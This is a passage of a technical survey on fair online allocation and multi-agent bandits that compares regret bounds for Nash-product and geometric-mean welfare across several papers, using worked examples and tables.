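No algorithm can do much better. Suppose there are two equally common types of goods, worth 2 and 3 to agent 1. Agent 2 values the first type at 1 and the second at either 1 or 1.01. If both are worth 1 to agent 2, the best fair allocation gives it all of the first type and none of the second, which is exactly half of its total value. If the second type is worth 1.01, the same allocation gives agent 2 slightly less than half and is therefore unfair. Telling 1 from 1.01 takes roughly 10,000 noisy observations, and each requires giving agent 2 a good of the second type, which agent 1 values much more. The numbers 10,000 and 0.01 illustrate the general bound at T = 1,000,000, where they equal T^(2/3) and T^(−1/3).

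The same mistake reduces Nash welfare very little. If the second type is worth 1.01 and a planner never gives any of it to agent 2, the loss over a million rounds is about 11. Nash welfare is nearly flat around its maximum, whereas a shortfall of half a percent violates a constraint.

Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, reduce the regret for proportionality to order √T when each agent's average values for the m types sum to 1. This normalisation makes every agent's fair share known in advance, so the algorithm only has to check the value of what an agent receives, which it learns from the allocations. Envy also depends on an agent's value for what others receive, which the algorithm can't observe without giving the agent those goods. Order T^(2/3) therefore remains the best possible regret for envy-freeness, even with the normalisation.

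Their algorithm uses upper confidence bounds to find fair lotteries with high total utility. For each pair of agent and type, it then looks for a fair lottery that explores that pair as much as possible while giving nearly as much total utility, and it averages these lotteries. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the numbers of agents and types.

The constraint ensures with high probability that, even while the algorithm is still learning, no agent ever faces lotteries worth less to them than equal chances. The Nash optimum is also envy-free and proportional, but an algorithm with low Nash regret can treat an agent badly in early rounds. Even later, a small loss in Nash welfare can coincide with a much larger loss for one agent, as in the pantry example.

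Fair lotteries can still produce unfair results. Procaccia and colleagues show that, when values are unknown at the time of allocation, no algorithm can keep the envy between final bundles below order √T with high probability. Their algorithm uses fixed lotteries after the trial phase, so it doesn't compensate an agent that has had bad luck. PACE, by contrast, raises an agent's multiplier when few of the goods the agent values have arrived.

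The Nash objective also protects an agent's share of what is left after everyone has the required minimum. Suppose agent 1 values bread at 1, agent 2 values milk at 1, and each values the other's favourite at almost nothing. A third good, cheese, is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.9 to agent 2, and all three goods are equally common. Bread and milk alone satisfy both fairness constraints, so maximising total utility under those constraints gives all the cheese to agent 1. With one good of each type, the utilities are then 2 and 1. The Nash solution divides the cheese and gives utilities of 1.56 and 1.40, for a total of 2.96 instead of 3. Unlike the Nash division, the constrained division also depends on the units of each agent's utility.

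## Bandits with several agents: learning to maximise the product of utilities

When a company sets a policy for its staff, or a conference decides how to review papers, one choice affects everybody and can't be divided up like goods, and people disagree about which choice is best. Hossain and colleagues model such decisions as a bandit with K arms and N agents.

In each round, the learner chooses a lottery over the arms and draws one arm from it. Every agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 from that arm. The learner sees all N rewards but learns nothing about the other arms. If μ_ij is agent i's mean reward from arm j, a lottery with probabilities p_j gives agent i an expected utility of

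u_i(p) = Σ_j p_j μ_ij.

As before, welfare is the Nash product of these expected utilities, and regret is the welfare lost compared with using the best lottery in every round.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 get 1 from arm 1 and nothing from arm 2, while agent 3 gets nothing from arm 1 and 1 from arm 2. Let q be the probability of pulling arm 1. The sum of expected utilities is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, which is largest at q = 1, where agent 3 gets nothing. The minimum utility is largest at q = 1/2, which gives agents 1 and 2 together no more influence than agent 3. The product is q²(1 − q). Its slope is q(2 − 3q), so it is largest at q = 2/3, as if each agent assigned a third of the probability to the arm they prefer.

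Hossain and colleagues point out that the lottery maximising the product of utilities always lies in the core: no group containing a fraction s of the agents could take a fraction s of the probability, divide it among the arms as they liked, and all be better off than under the whole lottery. The reason is that, as with divisible goods, if we switch to any other lottery, the ratios of new to old utility average at most 1 across agents. If every member of such a group could gain using a fraction s of the probability, each would have a ratio above 1/s when the group controlled all of it, and the average over all agents would exceed 1. In particular, each agent gets at least 1/N of the utility its favourite arm would give.

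Welfare is the product of the agents' expected utilities, so the learner can't estimate it by multiplying the rewards it sees in a round. It has to estimate each agent's mean reward from each arm, compute the expected utilities, and then multiply them.

### Three algorithms

The analysis rests on a simple fact about multiplication. If the numbers a_1, …, a_N and b_1, …, b_N all lie between 0 and 1, then

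|a_1 ⋯ a_N − b_1 ⋯ b_N| ≤ |a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_N − b_N|.

If every estimated mean is within ε of the truth, the estimated product of N agents' utilities is within Nε of the truth for every lottery at once. Changing one factor changes the product by the change in that factor times the other factors, none of which is above 1, so each of the N factors adds an error of at most ε. For example, raising ten utilities from 0.90 to 0.91 raises their product from 0.349 to 0.389, well within the limit of 0.10. The geometric mean is much steeper near zero, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is slower to learn.

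Hossain and colleagues adapt three standard bandit algorithms. One of them, explore-first, pulls each of the K arms L times, finds the lottery with the highest estimated product, and uses it for the remaining rounds. The trial phase adds at most KL to the regret, because the regret in any round is at most 1. The estimates are then off by about 1/√L, so each remaining round adds at most order N/√L. The total, KL + NT/√L, is smallest when L is of order (NT/K)^(2/3). Regret is then of order N^(2/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

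Epsilon-greedy spreads the trials over the whole run. In round t, it pulls the next arm in rotation with a probability that shrinks like t^(−1/3), and otherwise uses the lottery that currently looks best. It has the same regret bound and doesn't require T in advance.

The third algorithm is a version of UCB that chooses among lotteries. It adds a bonus to each lottery's estimated product and picks the lottery with the highest total. The bonus is

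α Σ_j p_j √(log(NKt) / n_j),

where n_j is the number of times the learner has pulled arm j. With α of order N, the bonus covers the possible error in the product, so the argument for ordinary UCB carries over and a round's regret is at most two bonuses. Bonuses are large only for lotteries that favour rarely pulled arms, and using such a lottery soon produces more pulls of those arms. Hossain and colleagues show that cumulative regret is of order NK√T, again ignoring logarithms.

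The factor N covers the case where all the agents' errors shift the product in the same direction. The errors are random, so they partly cancel, and for any one lottery the combined error grows like √N. The error bound must hold for all lotteries at once, which adds a factor of √K. Replacing N with √(NK) gives a second bound of order √N K^(3/2) √T, which is better when there are more agents than arms. The same change gives explore-first and epsilon-greedy a second bound of order N^(1/3)K^(2/3)T^(2/3).

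More general methods would do worse here or not apply. If every lottery is treated as a separate arm, the known regret bounds approach order T as K grows. Other methods achieve order √T regret but need a concave objective, which the product isn't. In the three-agent example, q²(1 − q) is convex for q below 1/3.

The lower bound of order √(KT) for ordinary bandits still applies. If all agents but one get a reward of 1 from every arm, the product equals the remaining agent's utility, and the problem is about as hard as an ordinary bandit. Order √T is therefore the best possible dependence on the number of rounds. In an ordinary bandit, UCB's regret grows only like log T when the arms' means are fixed and T increases. Hossain and colleagues leave open whether this is true with several agents.

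### A faster algorithm with lower regret

Explore-first and epsilon-greedy only need to find the lottery that maximises the estimated product, which a computer can do quickly because the logarithm of that product is concave. UCB over lotteries adds a bonus to the product, which destroys the concavity, and Hossain and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for maximising the sum.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) replaces each estimated mean with its upper confidence bound, capped at 1, before multiplying the agents' expected utilities. It then picks the lottery with the highest product. The logarithm of this product is still concave.

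The algorithm also uses narrower margins. For an estimated mean reward of m after n pulls, the margin is of order √((1 − m)/n) + 1/n, so it is small for agents whose reward is close to 1. The proof distinguishes two kinds of round.

- If many agents have optimistic utilities well below 1, the optimistic product is tiny. The true product of the best lottery can't be larger, so the round loses almost nothing. With 83 agents at 1/2 or below, for instance, the product is less than 10^(−24).
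- Otherwise, the amounts by which the agents' utilities fall short of 1 have a small sum, and so most margins are small. If 100 agents each fall short by 0.01, their margins are about 0.1/√n each and 10/√n together. Without the factor of 1 − m, they would add up to 100/√n.

The sum of the margins therefore grows like √N instead of N, and regret is of order √(NKT) + NK.

A second algorithm by Jones and colleagues has regret of order √(KT) + N²K, so for large enough T the leading term doesn't depend on the number of agents. It first pulls each arm on the order of N² times, and then considers only lotteries that give nearly every agent a utility close to 1. It again adds its bonus to the product, so it has no known efficient implementation. With 20 agents and four arms, the warm-up given by the paper's formula is longer than an entire run of 100 million rounds.

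The numbers in this table leave out constants and logarithms, so they indicate only how the bounds scale.

| Algorithm | Bound on cumulative regret | N = 10, K = 5, T = 1,000,000 | Known to run in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-first and epsilon-greedy | (NK min(N, K))^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 63,000 | Yes |
| UCB over lotteries | min(NK, √N K^(3/2)) √T | 35,000 | No |
| Jones and colleagues, main algorithm | √(NKT) + NK | 7,100 | Yes |
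| Jones and colleagues, long warm-up | √(KT) + N²K | 2,700 | No |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | √(KT) | 2,200 | |

Jones and colleagues compared their main algorithm with UCB over lotteries in simulations of three sizes. After 500,000 rounds, the average regrets were as follows.

| Agents and arms | Product under the best lottery | Regret of the new algorithm | Regret of UCB over lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
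| 4 and 2 | 0.94 | 1,806 | 1,832 |
| 20 and 4 | 0.64 | 15,322 | 21,655 |
| 80 and 8 | 0.08 | 9,966 | 12,874 |

The older algorithm did better early on when there were few agents. With four agents, all the optimistic means stayed at the cap of 1 for roughly the first 7,500 rounds, so the new algorithm ranked all arms equally. It overtook the older one after about 25,000 rounds.

Regret can be misleading when the best product is small. The new algorithm's regret is lower with 80 agents than with 20, but it is 25% of the best lottery's welfare with 80 agents, compared with 5% with 20. Mean rewards in the simulations were also typically around 0.96. Agents who get such high rewards from every arm have little to disagree about, so the simulations test the speed of learning more than the treatment of minorities.

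### Small products and weak guarantees

When agents disagree, the product can be so small that the regret bounds guarantee very little. In the earlier example where four agents want one arm and six want the other, the best product is 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 0.0012. A learner that always pulls the majority's arm gives four agents nothing, yet its regret after a million rounds is only about 1,200, well below the bound √(NKT) of about 4,500. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound allows a learner to ignore the minority in every round until T reaches about 14 million.

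This also bears on whether low regret limits violations of other fairness properties such as the core, a question Hossain and colleagues leave open. Always pulling the majority's arm violates the core, since the four agents could all gain if they had 40% of the probability to allocate. A regret bound of this kind can rule out such behaviour only over a long enough run, and the smaller the best product is, the longer the run must be.

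*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies the same kind of bandit but multiplies the agents' decision shares instead of their utilities. An agent's decision share is the total probability of its favourite arms. The two products are the same in the three-agent example, but they can differ sharply when a compromise is available. Suppose arm 1 is worth (1, 0) to two agents, arm 2 is worth (0, 1), and arm 3 is worth (0.9, 0.9). The product of utilities is highest when the learner always pulls arm 3, which gives each agent a utility of 0.9. The product of decision shares is highest when the learner pulls arms 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each, which gives each agent an expected utility of only 0.5. Both agents are worse off, and giving them equal influence over the decision seems a poor reason for that.

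### Probing before choosing

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, let the learner inspect some arms before it acts. The learner assigns each agent its own arm without overbooking any arm, as when a ride-hailing platform sends drivers to different pickup zones. Probing a zone reveals what each driver would earn there in that round. Probing also takes time, so the model multiplies the round's welfare by a factor that decreases with the number of probes.

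The learner computes each driver's expected reward given the probe results, averaging over the assignment lottery. It multiplies these expectations across drivers, then averages the product over the possible probe results.

Finding the best set of zones to probe is hard even when the reward distributions are known. Xu and colleagues use a greedy method that guarantees at least 0.387/ζ of the best achievable welfare, where ζ is at least 1 and depends on how far the method's simplified objective overstates the real one. When the distributions are unknown, they combine this method with upper confidence bounds and state a regret bound of order ζ(√(NKT) + NK), up to logarithms. It isn't clear how the two results are consistent, because the regret is measured against the best possible probing, and a method that lost a constant fraction of welfare in every round would have regret proportional to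 T.

In simulations based on New York taxi data, with rewards that could take several values, regret after 3,000 rounds was 65% lower than for a version of Jones and colleagues' algorithm without probing. For numerical stability, the simulations used the geometric mean of the agents' utilities, whereas the theory uses their product.

### Comparisons instead of scores

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to rate either one. In a duelling bandit, the learner picks two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) extends this to N users who each report a preference, such as customers affected by which dish a restaurant discounts.

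Each user is assumed to have a favourite arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. An arm's score for a user is twice the probability that it beats this favourite, so the favourite scores 1. Welfare is the product of the users' expected scores, and regret is computed from the average welfare of the two lotteries from which the learner draws its arms.

When the learner observes duels instead of ordinary rewards, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order min(K, N)^(1/3) T^(2/3). To learn an arm's score for a user, the learner has to play it against that user's favourite, which may be worth nothing to everyone else. Each such duel adds at least half of the best product to the regret. If two arms' scores differ by ε, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² duels, while choosing the wrong one for the whole run adds regret of order εT. When ε is of order T^(−1/3),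 both sources of regret are of order T^(2/3). With ordinary rewards, the learner finds out how good an arm is for everyone by pulling it.

Ahmed and Ghasemi's algorithms first run a tournament to identify each user's favourite, then estimate scores with either explore-first or epsilon-greedy. Both match the T^(2/3) rate up to logarithmic factors, though their bounds grow faster with the number of users. Finding the favourites adds a term of order NK/Δ² to the regret bounds, where Δ is the smallest gap between any user's preference probability and one half.

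In simulations with ten users and ten arms, the explore-first version had about half the regret of algorithms that maximise total score. The worst-off user's score was 50% higher, and the average score was only 3% lower.

A preference probability measures how consistently someone prefers one option, which need not match how strongly they prefer it. A user who only slightly prefers tea to coffee but always picks tea gives coffee a score of zero, the same as a user who can't stand coffee. Because the product of utilities is very sensitive to zeros, it could give a lot of weight to very mild preferences.

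### Several learners with different priorities

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studies N agents who each pull their own arms and receive rewards with several components. Each agent has its own weights for these components. An arm's utility for an agent is the weighted sum of the arm's mean rewards, averaged over all the places where agents pull it. Welfare is the product of these utilities across agents, and regret is the sum of the losses from every agent's choice of lottery.

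No central planner sees all the data. Agents exchange estimates with their neighbours over links that each work with probability c in a given round. They also know their neighbours' weights, so an agent can use each reward it observes to calculate what the same outcome would have been worth to a neighbour. In Wang and Xu's simulations with four agents and 1,500 rounds, regret no longer levelled off when they removed either the exchange of estimates or these calculations.

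They prove a regret bound of order N²K T^(3/4)/√c, up to logarithms. For a weaker objective, Pareto regret, they prove a bound of order √T. An arm's Pareto regret is the smallest amount that must be added to every component of its mean reward so that no other arm is better in every component. This measure requires no judgment about how to trade off one agent's priorities against another's.

Wang and Xu attribute the slower rate to fairness and call it unavoidable, because rewards differ from place to place and agents can't simply pool their observations. But they argue this informally and don't prove a lower bound, and their algorithm for Pareto regret handles the same differences between places. The gap between T^(3/4) and √T may therefore be due more to the method of proof than to any real difficulty in maximising the product.

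## Bandits with several agents: why the geometric mean is harder to learn

When ten agents split four to six over two arms, a learner that always pulls the majority's arm has a regret of only about 1,200 after a million rounds if the score is the product of the agents' utilities. Its regret under the geometric mean is about 510,000, because the best lottery scores 0.51 per round and the learner scores zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that the geometric mean is the more reasonable objective for learning, since doubling every agent's utility doubles the score. They were the first to study regret under it in this model, and found it harder to learn. With N agents and T rounds, the best possible worst-case regret grows like √T for the product, but like T^((N−1)/N) for the geometric mean.

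### Steep welfare near zero

If one agent has utility u and the other N − 1 agents have utility 1, the product is u and the geometric mean is u^(1/N). The product has slope 1 everywhere, while the geometric mean has slope u^(−(N−1)/N)/N, which grows without limit as u falls towards zero. With ten agents, the latter slope is 0.1 at u = 1 and about 50 at u = 0.001.

If nine of ten agents have utility 1, raising the tenth agent's utility from 0 to 0.001 adds only 0.001 to the product but raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 0.50. A learner that can't distinguish a utility of 0.001 from 0 could therefore lose half of the maximum welfare.

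A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The product is Lipschitz on utilities between 0 and 1, so an error of ε in every agent's estimated utility changes it by at most Nε, but the geometric mean is not Lipschitz on the same range.

### What low product regret guarantees

The product and the geometric mean have the same best lottery when mean rewards are fixed, so an algorithm with low product regret also has some guarantee for the geometric mean. For any products a ≥ b between 0 and 1,

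a^(1/N) − b^(1/N) ≤ (a − b)^(1/N).

A round that loses r in the product loses at most r^(1/N) in the geometric mean. If the product losses total R over T rounds, the total loss in the geometric mean is largest when R is spread evenly, which gives T(R/T)^(1/N). With R of order √T, this is of order T^(1−1/(2N)). For example, with ten agents, a million rounds and R = √T, the average loss per round is 0.001 in the product but can be about 0.50 in the geometric mean.

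This is a worst case over all possible problems. If the best lottery has a geometric mean W above zero, a round's loss in the geometric mean is at most its loss in the product divided by W^(N−1). On any one problem W stays the same as T grows, so the product algorithms also have regret of order √T for the geometric mean. But the factor 1/W^(N−1) is about 430 in the four-against-six example, even though W is 0.51, and it grows without limit as W approaches zero. A worst-case bound has to cover problems where W is much smaller than 1/T^(1/(2N)), and for those this argument gives no useful bound.

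### Narrower margins for small rewards

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues first pulls each arm on the order of log(KT) times. It then plays the lottery that scores highest under upper confidence bounds on the agents' mean rewards, as the main algorithm of Jones and colleagues does for the product.

The main change is in the margins. A reward between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so averages are especially precise when m is close to 0 or 1. Jones and colleagues use margins that shrink as the average reward approaches 1, but for the geometric mean, precision matters most near 0.

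Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the rewards, gives a margin of order 1/√n after n pulls. Bernstein-type inequalities also use the variance and give a margin of order √(m/n) + 1/n for an arm with mean reward m. After 10,000 pulls of an arm with mean reward 0.0001, the two margins are about 0.01 and 0.0002, ignoring constants and logarithms. If an arm gives no reward in n pulls, a Bernstein-type inequality shows that its mean is at most of order 1/n, while Hoeffding's inequality only shows that it is at most of order 1/√n.

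The proof picks a threshold σ and treats two kinds of round separately.

- In some rounds, at least one agent's utility under the chosen lottery is below σ. The Bernstein margin ensures that this agent's optimistic utility is at most about 2σ, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. The optimistic welfare is then at most of order σ^(1/N), plus a similar small term. The best lottery's true welfare can't be higher than the optimistic welfare of the lottery the learner chose, so the round loses little. These rounds add at most order Tσ^(1/N) + K^(1/N)T^((N−1)/N) to the regret.
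- In the other rounds, every agent's utility is at least σ, which limits the slope. The margin for a small utility u also contains a factor of √u, which partly offsets the steep slope. These rounds add at most order σ^(1/N−1/2) K√T, apart from smaller terms.

A lower threshold reduces the first contribution and raises the second. They balance at σ = K²/T, and regret is then of order K^(2/N) T^((N−1)/N) + K, up to logarithms. With Hoeffding margins, the second contribution would be σ^(−(N−1)/N) √(KT). The best threshold would then be √(K/T), and regret would be of order K^(1/(2N)) T^(1−1/(2N)), which is the same rate in T as the bound derived from product regret.

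The table leaves out K, constants and logarithms.

| Agents | Per-round regret after a million rounds, Hoeffding | Per-round regret after a million rounds, Bernstein | Rounds until the Bernstein term falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 10²⁰ |

Two agents cost no more than the usual √T. With ten, the guarantee after a million rounds is weak, and waiting longer barely helps.

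The geometric-mean bound can still give a stronger guarantee, despite its slower rate. In the four-against-six example, the product bound can't rule out a learner that always pulls the majority's arm until T reaches about 14 million. The geometric-mean bound rules it out after about 3,400 rounds, because ignoring four agents adds 0.51 to the geometric-mean regret in every round, compared with 0.0012 for the product. Both round counts leave out constants and logarithms.

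### A nearly worthless arm among worthless ones

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a better rate in T. In the simplified version of their hard problem that they describe, all agents except agent 1 get a reward of 1 from every arm. Agent 1 gets nothing from K − 1 of the arms and a reward of 1 with probability about K/T from the remaining one. (The full proof uses a far smaller probability, about 10^(−28) times K/T for ten agents and five arms.) A learner that spreads its pulls evenly pulls the good arm about T/K times and expects about one reward for agent 1. For much of the run it has no evidence about which arm is good, so an even lottery is the best it can do.

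The even lottery gives agent 1 an expected utility of 1/T, while always pulling the good arm would give K/T. The loss per round is therefore

(K/T)^(1/N) − (1/T)^(1/N),

which is of order T^(−1/N) for fixed K and N. With ten agents, five arms and a million rounds, it is 0.295 − 0.251 = 0.044. A learner that plays the even lottery until agent 1's first reward, and the good arm from then on, has an expected regret of about 28,000.

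The same problem is trivial when the objective is the product. The best lottery's product is 0.000005, so no learner's regret can exceed 5 over a million rounds. The hardest problems for the product have arms with mean rewards close to 1/2 and gaps of order √(K/T), as in an ordinary bandit.

Which figure better describes the harm depends on the argument about units in the section on axioms. Agent 1 can expect at most five rewards in a million rounds, and only one under the even lottery. If only ratios matter, agent 1 suffers a serious loss, 80% of what it could have had. If every agent's reward is something like a day of good health, a loss of four days in a million is hard to care about, and the geometric mean exaggerates it.

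### The dependence on arms and agents

The lower bound is of order (log K/N)³ K^(1/N) T^((N−1)/N) when N is at least log K and T is large enough. It is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of K^(1/N)(N/log K)³. Zhang and colleagues leave open the right dependence on K and N.

The factor of K^(1/N) in the gap is small, at most about 2.7 when N is at least log K. It also seems avoidable. For rounds where every utility is at least σ, the proof bounds the errors from the K arms one at a time, which gives the factor K√T. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the sum over arms gives √(KT) instead. The best threshold then becomes K/T, and the upper bound becomes K^(1/N) T^((N−1)/N) + K, with the same power of K as the lower bound. Ahmed and Ghasemi quote the result with K^(1/N), although the theorem has K^(2/N).

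The factor (N/log K)³ matters more. With ten agents and five arms it is about 240, so the proved lower bound is far below the loss of 28,000 in the example. Most later work on bandits with several agents, including the papers by Xu and colleagues, by Wang and Xu, and by Ahmed and Ghasemi, returns to the product, and its bounds don't bear on this question.

### A floor under every utility

All the difficulty comes from utilities close to zero. Suppose every agent's mean reward from every arm is at least c > 0. Then every lottery gives every agent at least c, so the geometric mean is Lipschitz on the possible utilities. If no agent's estimated utility is off by more than ε, the geometric mean is off by at most ε/c. A UCB algorithm's estimation errors add up to order √(KT) over T rounds, so regret is at most of order √(KT)/c, up to logarithms.

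The factor 1/c is a loose upper bound. With ten agents and a floor of c = 0.1, an error of ε in every utility changes the geometric mean by less than 2ε, while the factor 1/c would allow 10ε. A modest floor therefore makes the geometric mean nearly as easy to learn as an ordinary average. With c = 0.001, the change can reach about 51ε.

Whether utilities have a positive floor depends on where one sets zero. Setting it at Kaneko and Nakamura's worst state guarantees a floor on any fixed menu, but setting it at the lowest possible reward, as learning papers usually do, does not. Lowering the zero to make learning easier would also change which lottery is best, so the moral question of where to set it has to come first.

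*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a different problem. In each round, m identical resources go to N people, at most one each, and only recipients get any utility. The learner chooses each person's probability of receiving a resource, and welfare depends on expected utilities. For any welfare function that is concave, never falls when someone gains, and is Lipschitz with constant L, the paper's UCB algorithm has regret of order L(N + √(NmT)), up to logarithms. The paper gives L = u_max/u_min for the p-means, where u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest utilities a recipient can get. This constant needs a further condition, because someone with a very small chance of a resource has an expected utility near zero however valuable the resource is.

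The problem Pardeshi and colleagues study requires no learning for Nash welfare with equal weights. A person's expected utility is the mean value of a resource to that person times the probability of getting one. The mean values multiply the welfare of every allocation by the same number, so equal probabilities are best whatever the values are. In their simulations with 50 people, regret for the p-means fell as p rose to 0 and increased again as p approached 1. Individual-scale invariance makes learning unnecessary when each person's utility depends only on that person's own probability, but when agents share arms, the learner has to know how each agent ranks them.

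### Rewards that vary from round to round

So far the rewards have had fixed means, and welfare has been the geometric mean of the agents' mean utilities. Zhang and colleagues also consider an adversary who chooses the rewards for every round in advance. Each round's welfare is then the geometric mean of the agents' utilities from the lottery under that round's rewards. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed lottery in hindsight.

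With bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T in this setting, even with two agents and two arms. In an example that shows this, agent 2 always gets a reward of 1, while agent 1's rewards are 0 or 1 and come from one of two distributions, the same one in every round.

| Agent 1's reward from arm 1 and arm 2 | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
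| 0 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under both distributions, A and B, arm 1 rewards agent 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 does so with probability 0.5. The learner sees rewards only from the arm it pulls, so its observations have the same distribution under A and B, and it cannot distinguish the two however much data it collects.

The best lotteries differ, though. Let q be the probability of arm 1. When only arm 1 pays, agent 1's utility is q and welfare is √q. When only arm 2 pays, welfare is √(1 − q). When both or neither pay, the lottery makes no difference. Expected welfare per round is therefore

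- 0.1√q + 0.2√(1 − q) + 0.3 under A, which is highest at q = 0.2;
- 0.2√q + 0.3√(1 − q) + 0.2 under B, which is highest at q = 4/13, or about 0.31.

Any value of q loses at least about 0.0005 per round under one of the two distributions, and the learner can't find out which one it faces, so its regret is proportional to T. The loss in this example is small, roughly 500 over a million rounds, but the loss per round doesn't shrink as T grows. Zhang and colleagues put the loss per round at 1/500 in their proof, which is about four times too high at the threshold they use, but the argument works for any positive loss.

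Although the adversary only draws rewards independently from a fixed distribution, the problem is impossible because the score takes the square root in each round, before averaging over rounds. If welfare depended on mean utilities, as in the earlier bounds, it would be √(0.4q + 0.5(1 − q)) under both distributions. Always pulling arm 2 would then be best under both, and the learner could find this out at the usual √T rate for two agents.

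The product is no easier to learn. If one agent's utility is always 1, the product equals the other agent's utility and only the average rewards matter, so Zhang and colleagues use a pair of distributions in which both agents' rewards vary. The expected product is 1/4 + q(1 − q)/16 under one, where an even lottery is best, and 1/4 − q(1 − q)/16 under the other, where pulling a single arm is best. Again, each arm's rewards look the same under both distributions.

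This may seem to contradict known results on bandit convex optimisation, where regret of order √T is achievable. In that problem, an adversary chooses a concave reward function (equivalently, a convex loss) for each round, and the learner picks a point and observes the function's value there. The geometric mean is concave in the lottery, so the multi-agent bandit looks like a special case.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the two problems give the learner different feedback. In bandit convex optimisation, a learner that chose q = 0.2 would observe a welfare of 0.45 in a round where only arm 1 rewards agent 1, 0.89 where only arm 2 does, 0 where neither does, and 1 where both do. It could count how often each case occurs and soon tell A from B. In the multi-agent bandit, the learner draws one arm and sees a reward of 0 or 1. The average of these rewards is an unbiased estimate of agent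 1's utility, but the average of their square roots is not an unbiased estimate of the square root of that utility. A learner that could divide each round between the arms would get the more informative feedback. An example is a venue that plays two kinds of music every evening and measures total enjoyment.

### Full information

If the learner sees every arm's rewards after each round, regret of order √T is possible even against an adversary. Zhang and colleagues use follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard method that replaces each past round's welfare with a linear approximation and plays the lottery that maximises the sum of these approximations minus a penalty that prevents abrupt changes. Ordinary penalties work only if the slope of the welfare function is bounded, which the geometric mean's is not, so choosing the penalty is the main difficulty.

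One suitable penalty is the log-barrier, the sum of −log p_i over the arms, which becomes infinite when any arm's probability reaches zero. To see why it works, let g_i be the slope of a round's welfare in arm i's probability. The regret bound has the form

K log T/η + η Σ_t Σ_i p_i² g_i²,

where η controls the strength of the penalty. Each slope appears multiplied by the arm's probability. Welfare never falls when someone gains, so the slopes are not negative, and the inner sum is at most (Σ_i p_i g_i)². Concavity implies that Σ_i p_i g_i is at most the welfare of the current lottery minus the welfare when everyone has zero, which can't exceed 1.

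A steep slope does no harm because it occurs only where the probability is small. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 from arm 1 and nothing from the other arms, arm 1 has probability 0.0001, and nine other agents get 1 from every arm. Agent 1's contribution to the slope is about 400, but multiplying it by arm 1's probability gives 0.04.

The bound is now K log T/η + ηT, and choosing η to minimize it gives regret of order √(KT log T). This rate doesn't depend on the number of agents, and it holds for every concave welfare function that takes values between 0 and 1 and never falls when an agent gains. With five arms and a million rounds, it is about 8,300, ignoring constants.

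A second penalty, based on Tsallis entropy, works better when there are many arms and few agents. It uses the sum of p_i^(2/N) instead of logarithms, so a probability of zero has a finite penalty. Its regret is of order K^(1/2−1/N) √(NT), up to logarithms. With 1,000 arms, three agents and a million rounds, this is about 5,500, compared with about 118,000 for the log-barrier.

Regret can be much lower still if at least one agent in each round is indifferent between all the arms. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of order ((N − M)/M) K log T when M agents are indifferent in each round, even if they are not the same agents each time. With ten agents, one of them indifferent in each round, five arms and a million rounds, this expression is about 620.

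Curvature in the objective speeds up learning because a lottery close to the best one loses very little. If arm 1 gives two agents 1 each, arm 2 gives them nothing, and a lottery plays arm 1 with probability q, the geometric mean of their expected rewards is q, which is a straight line. Adding a third agent who always gets 1 changes it to q^(2/3), which is curved. Exponentially weighted online optimisation exploits this curvature by averaging all possible lotteries, with more weight on those that would have done well so far. The online Newton step is a faster method for curved objectives, but it needs a limit on the slope and so doesn't apply.

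Adding an imaginary agent with a constant utility of 1 would satisfy the condition, but it would also change the exponent in each round's score from 1/N to 1/(N + 1). When rewards vary, this can change which lottery is best.

The two bounds score different things, so richer feedback alone does not explain the change from T^((N−1)/N) to √T. Suppose there are two arms and only agent 1 cares which one the learner pulls. The first arm gives agent 1 a reward with probability 1/T in each round, and the second never does. Even a learner that sees both arms has about a 37% chance of seeing no reward in T rounds, in which case it cannot tell which arm is better. If the score depends on mean utilities, its regret is still of order T^((N−1)/N) for a fixed number of agents. If the score uses each round's actual rewards, only rounds in which the first arm gives a reward can add to regret. There is one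 such round on average, so expected regret is at most 1.

### Scoring accumulated utility

One can also add up each agent's utility over the whole run before taking the geometric mean. Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, study a general form of this problem. Each pull produces a list of numbers, here the agents' rewards, and the goal is to maximise a concave function of their averages over all T rounds. If the function is L-Lipschitz in the max norm, their UCB algorithm has per-round regret of order L√(K/T), up to logarithmic factors.

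If every agent's utility is at least c > 0, then L is at most 1/c and the bound covers the geometric mean. Without such a minimum it doesn't, and accumulating utilities does not remove the problem, because the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues also holds for the geometric mean of accumulated expected utilities. The geometric mean is concave, so the score of the average utilities is at least the average of the per-round scores. The proof first replaces the per-round scores with this larger quantity, then shows that the learner's regret is still of order T^((N−1)/N). The same inequality extends the upper bound to accumulated utilities, so both ways of scoring give the same rate in T when mean rewards are fixed.

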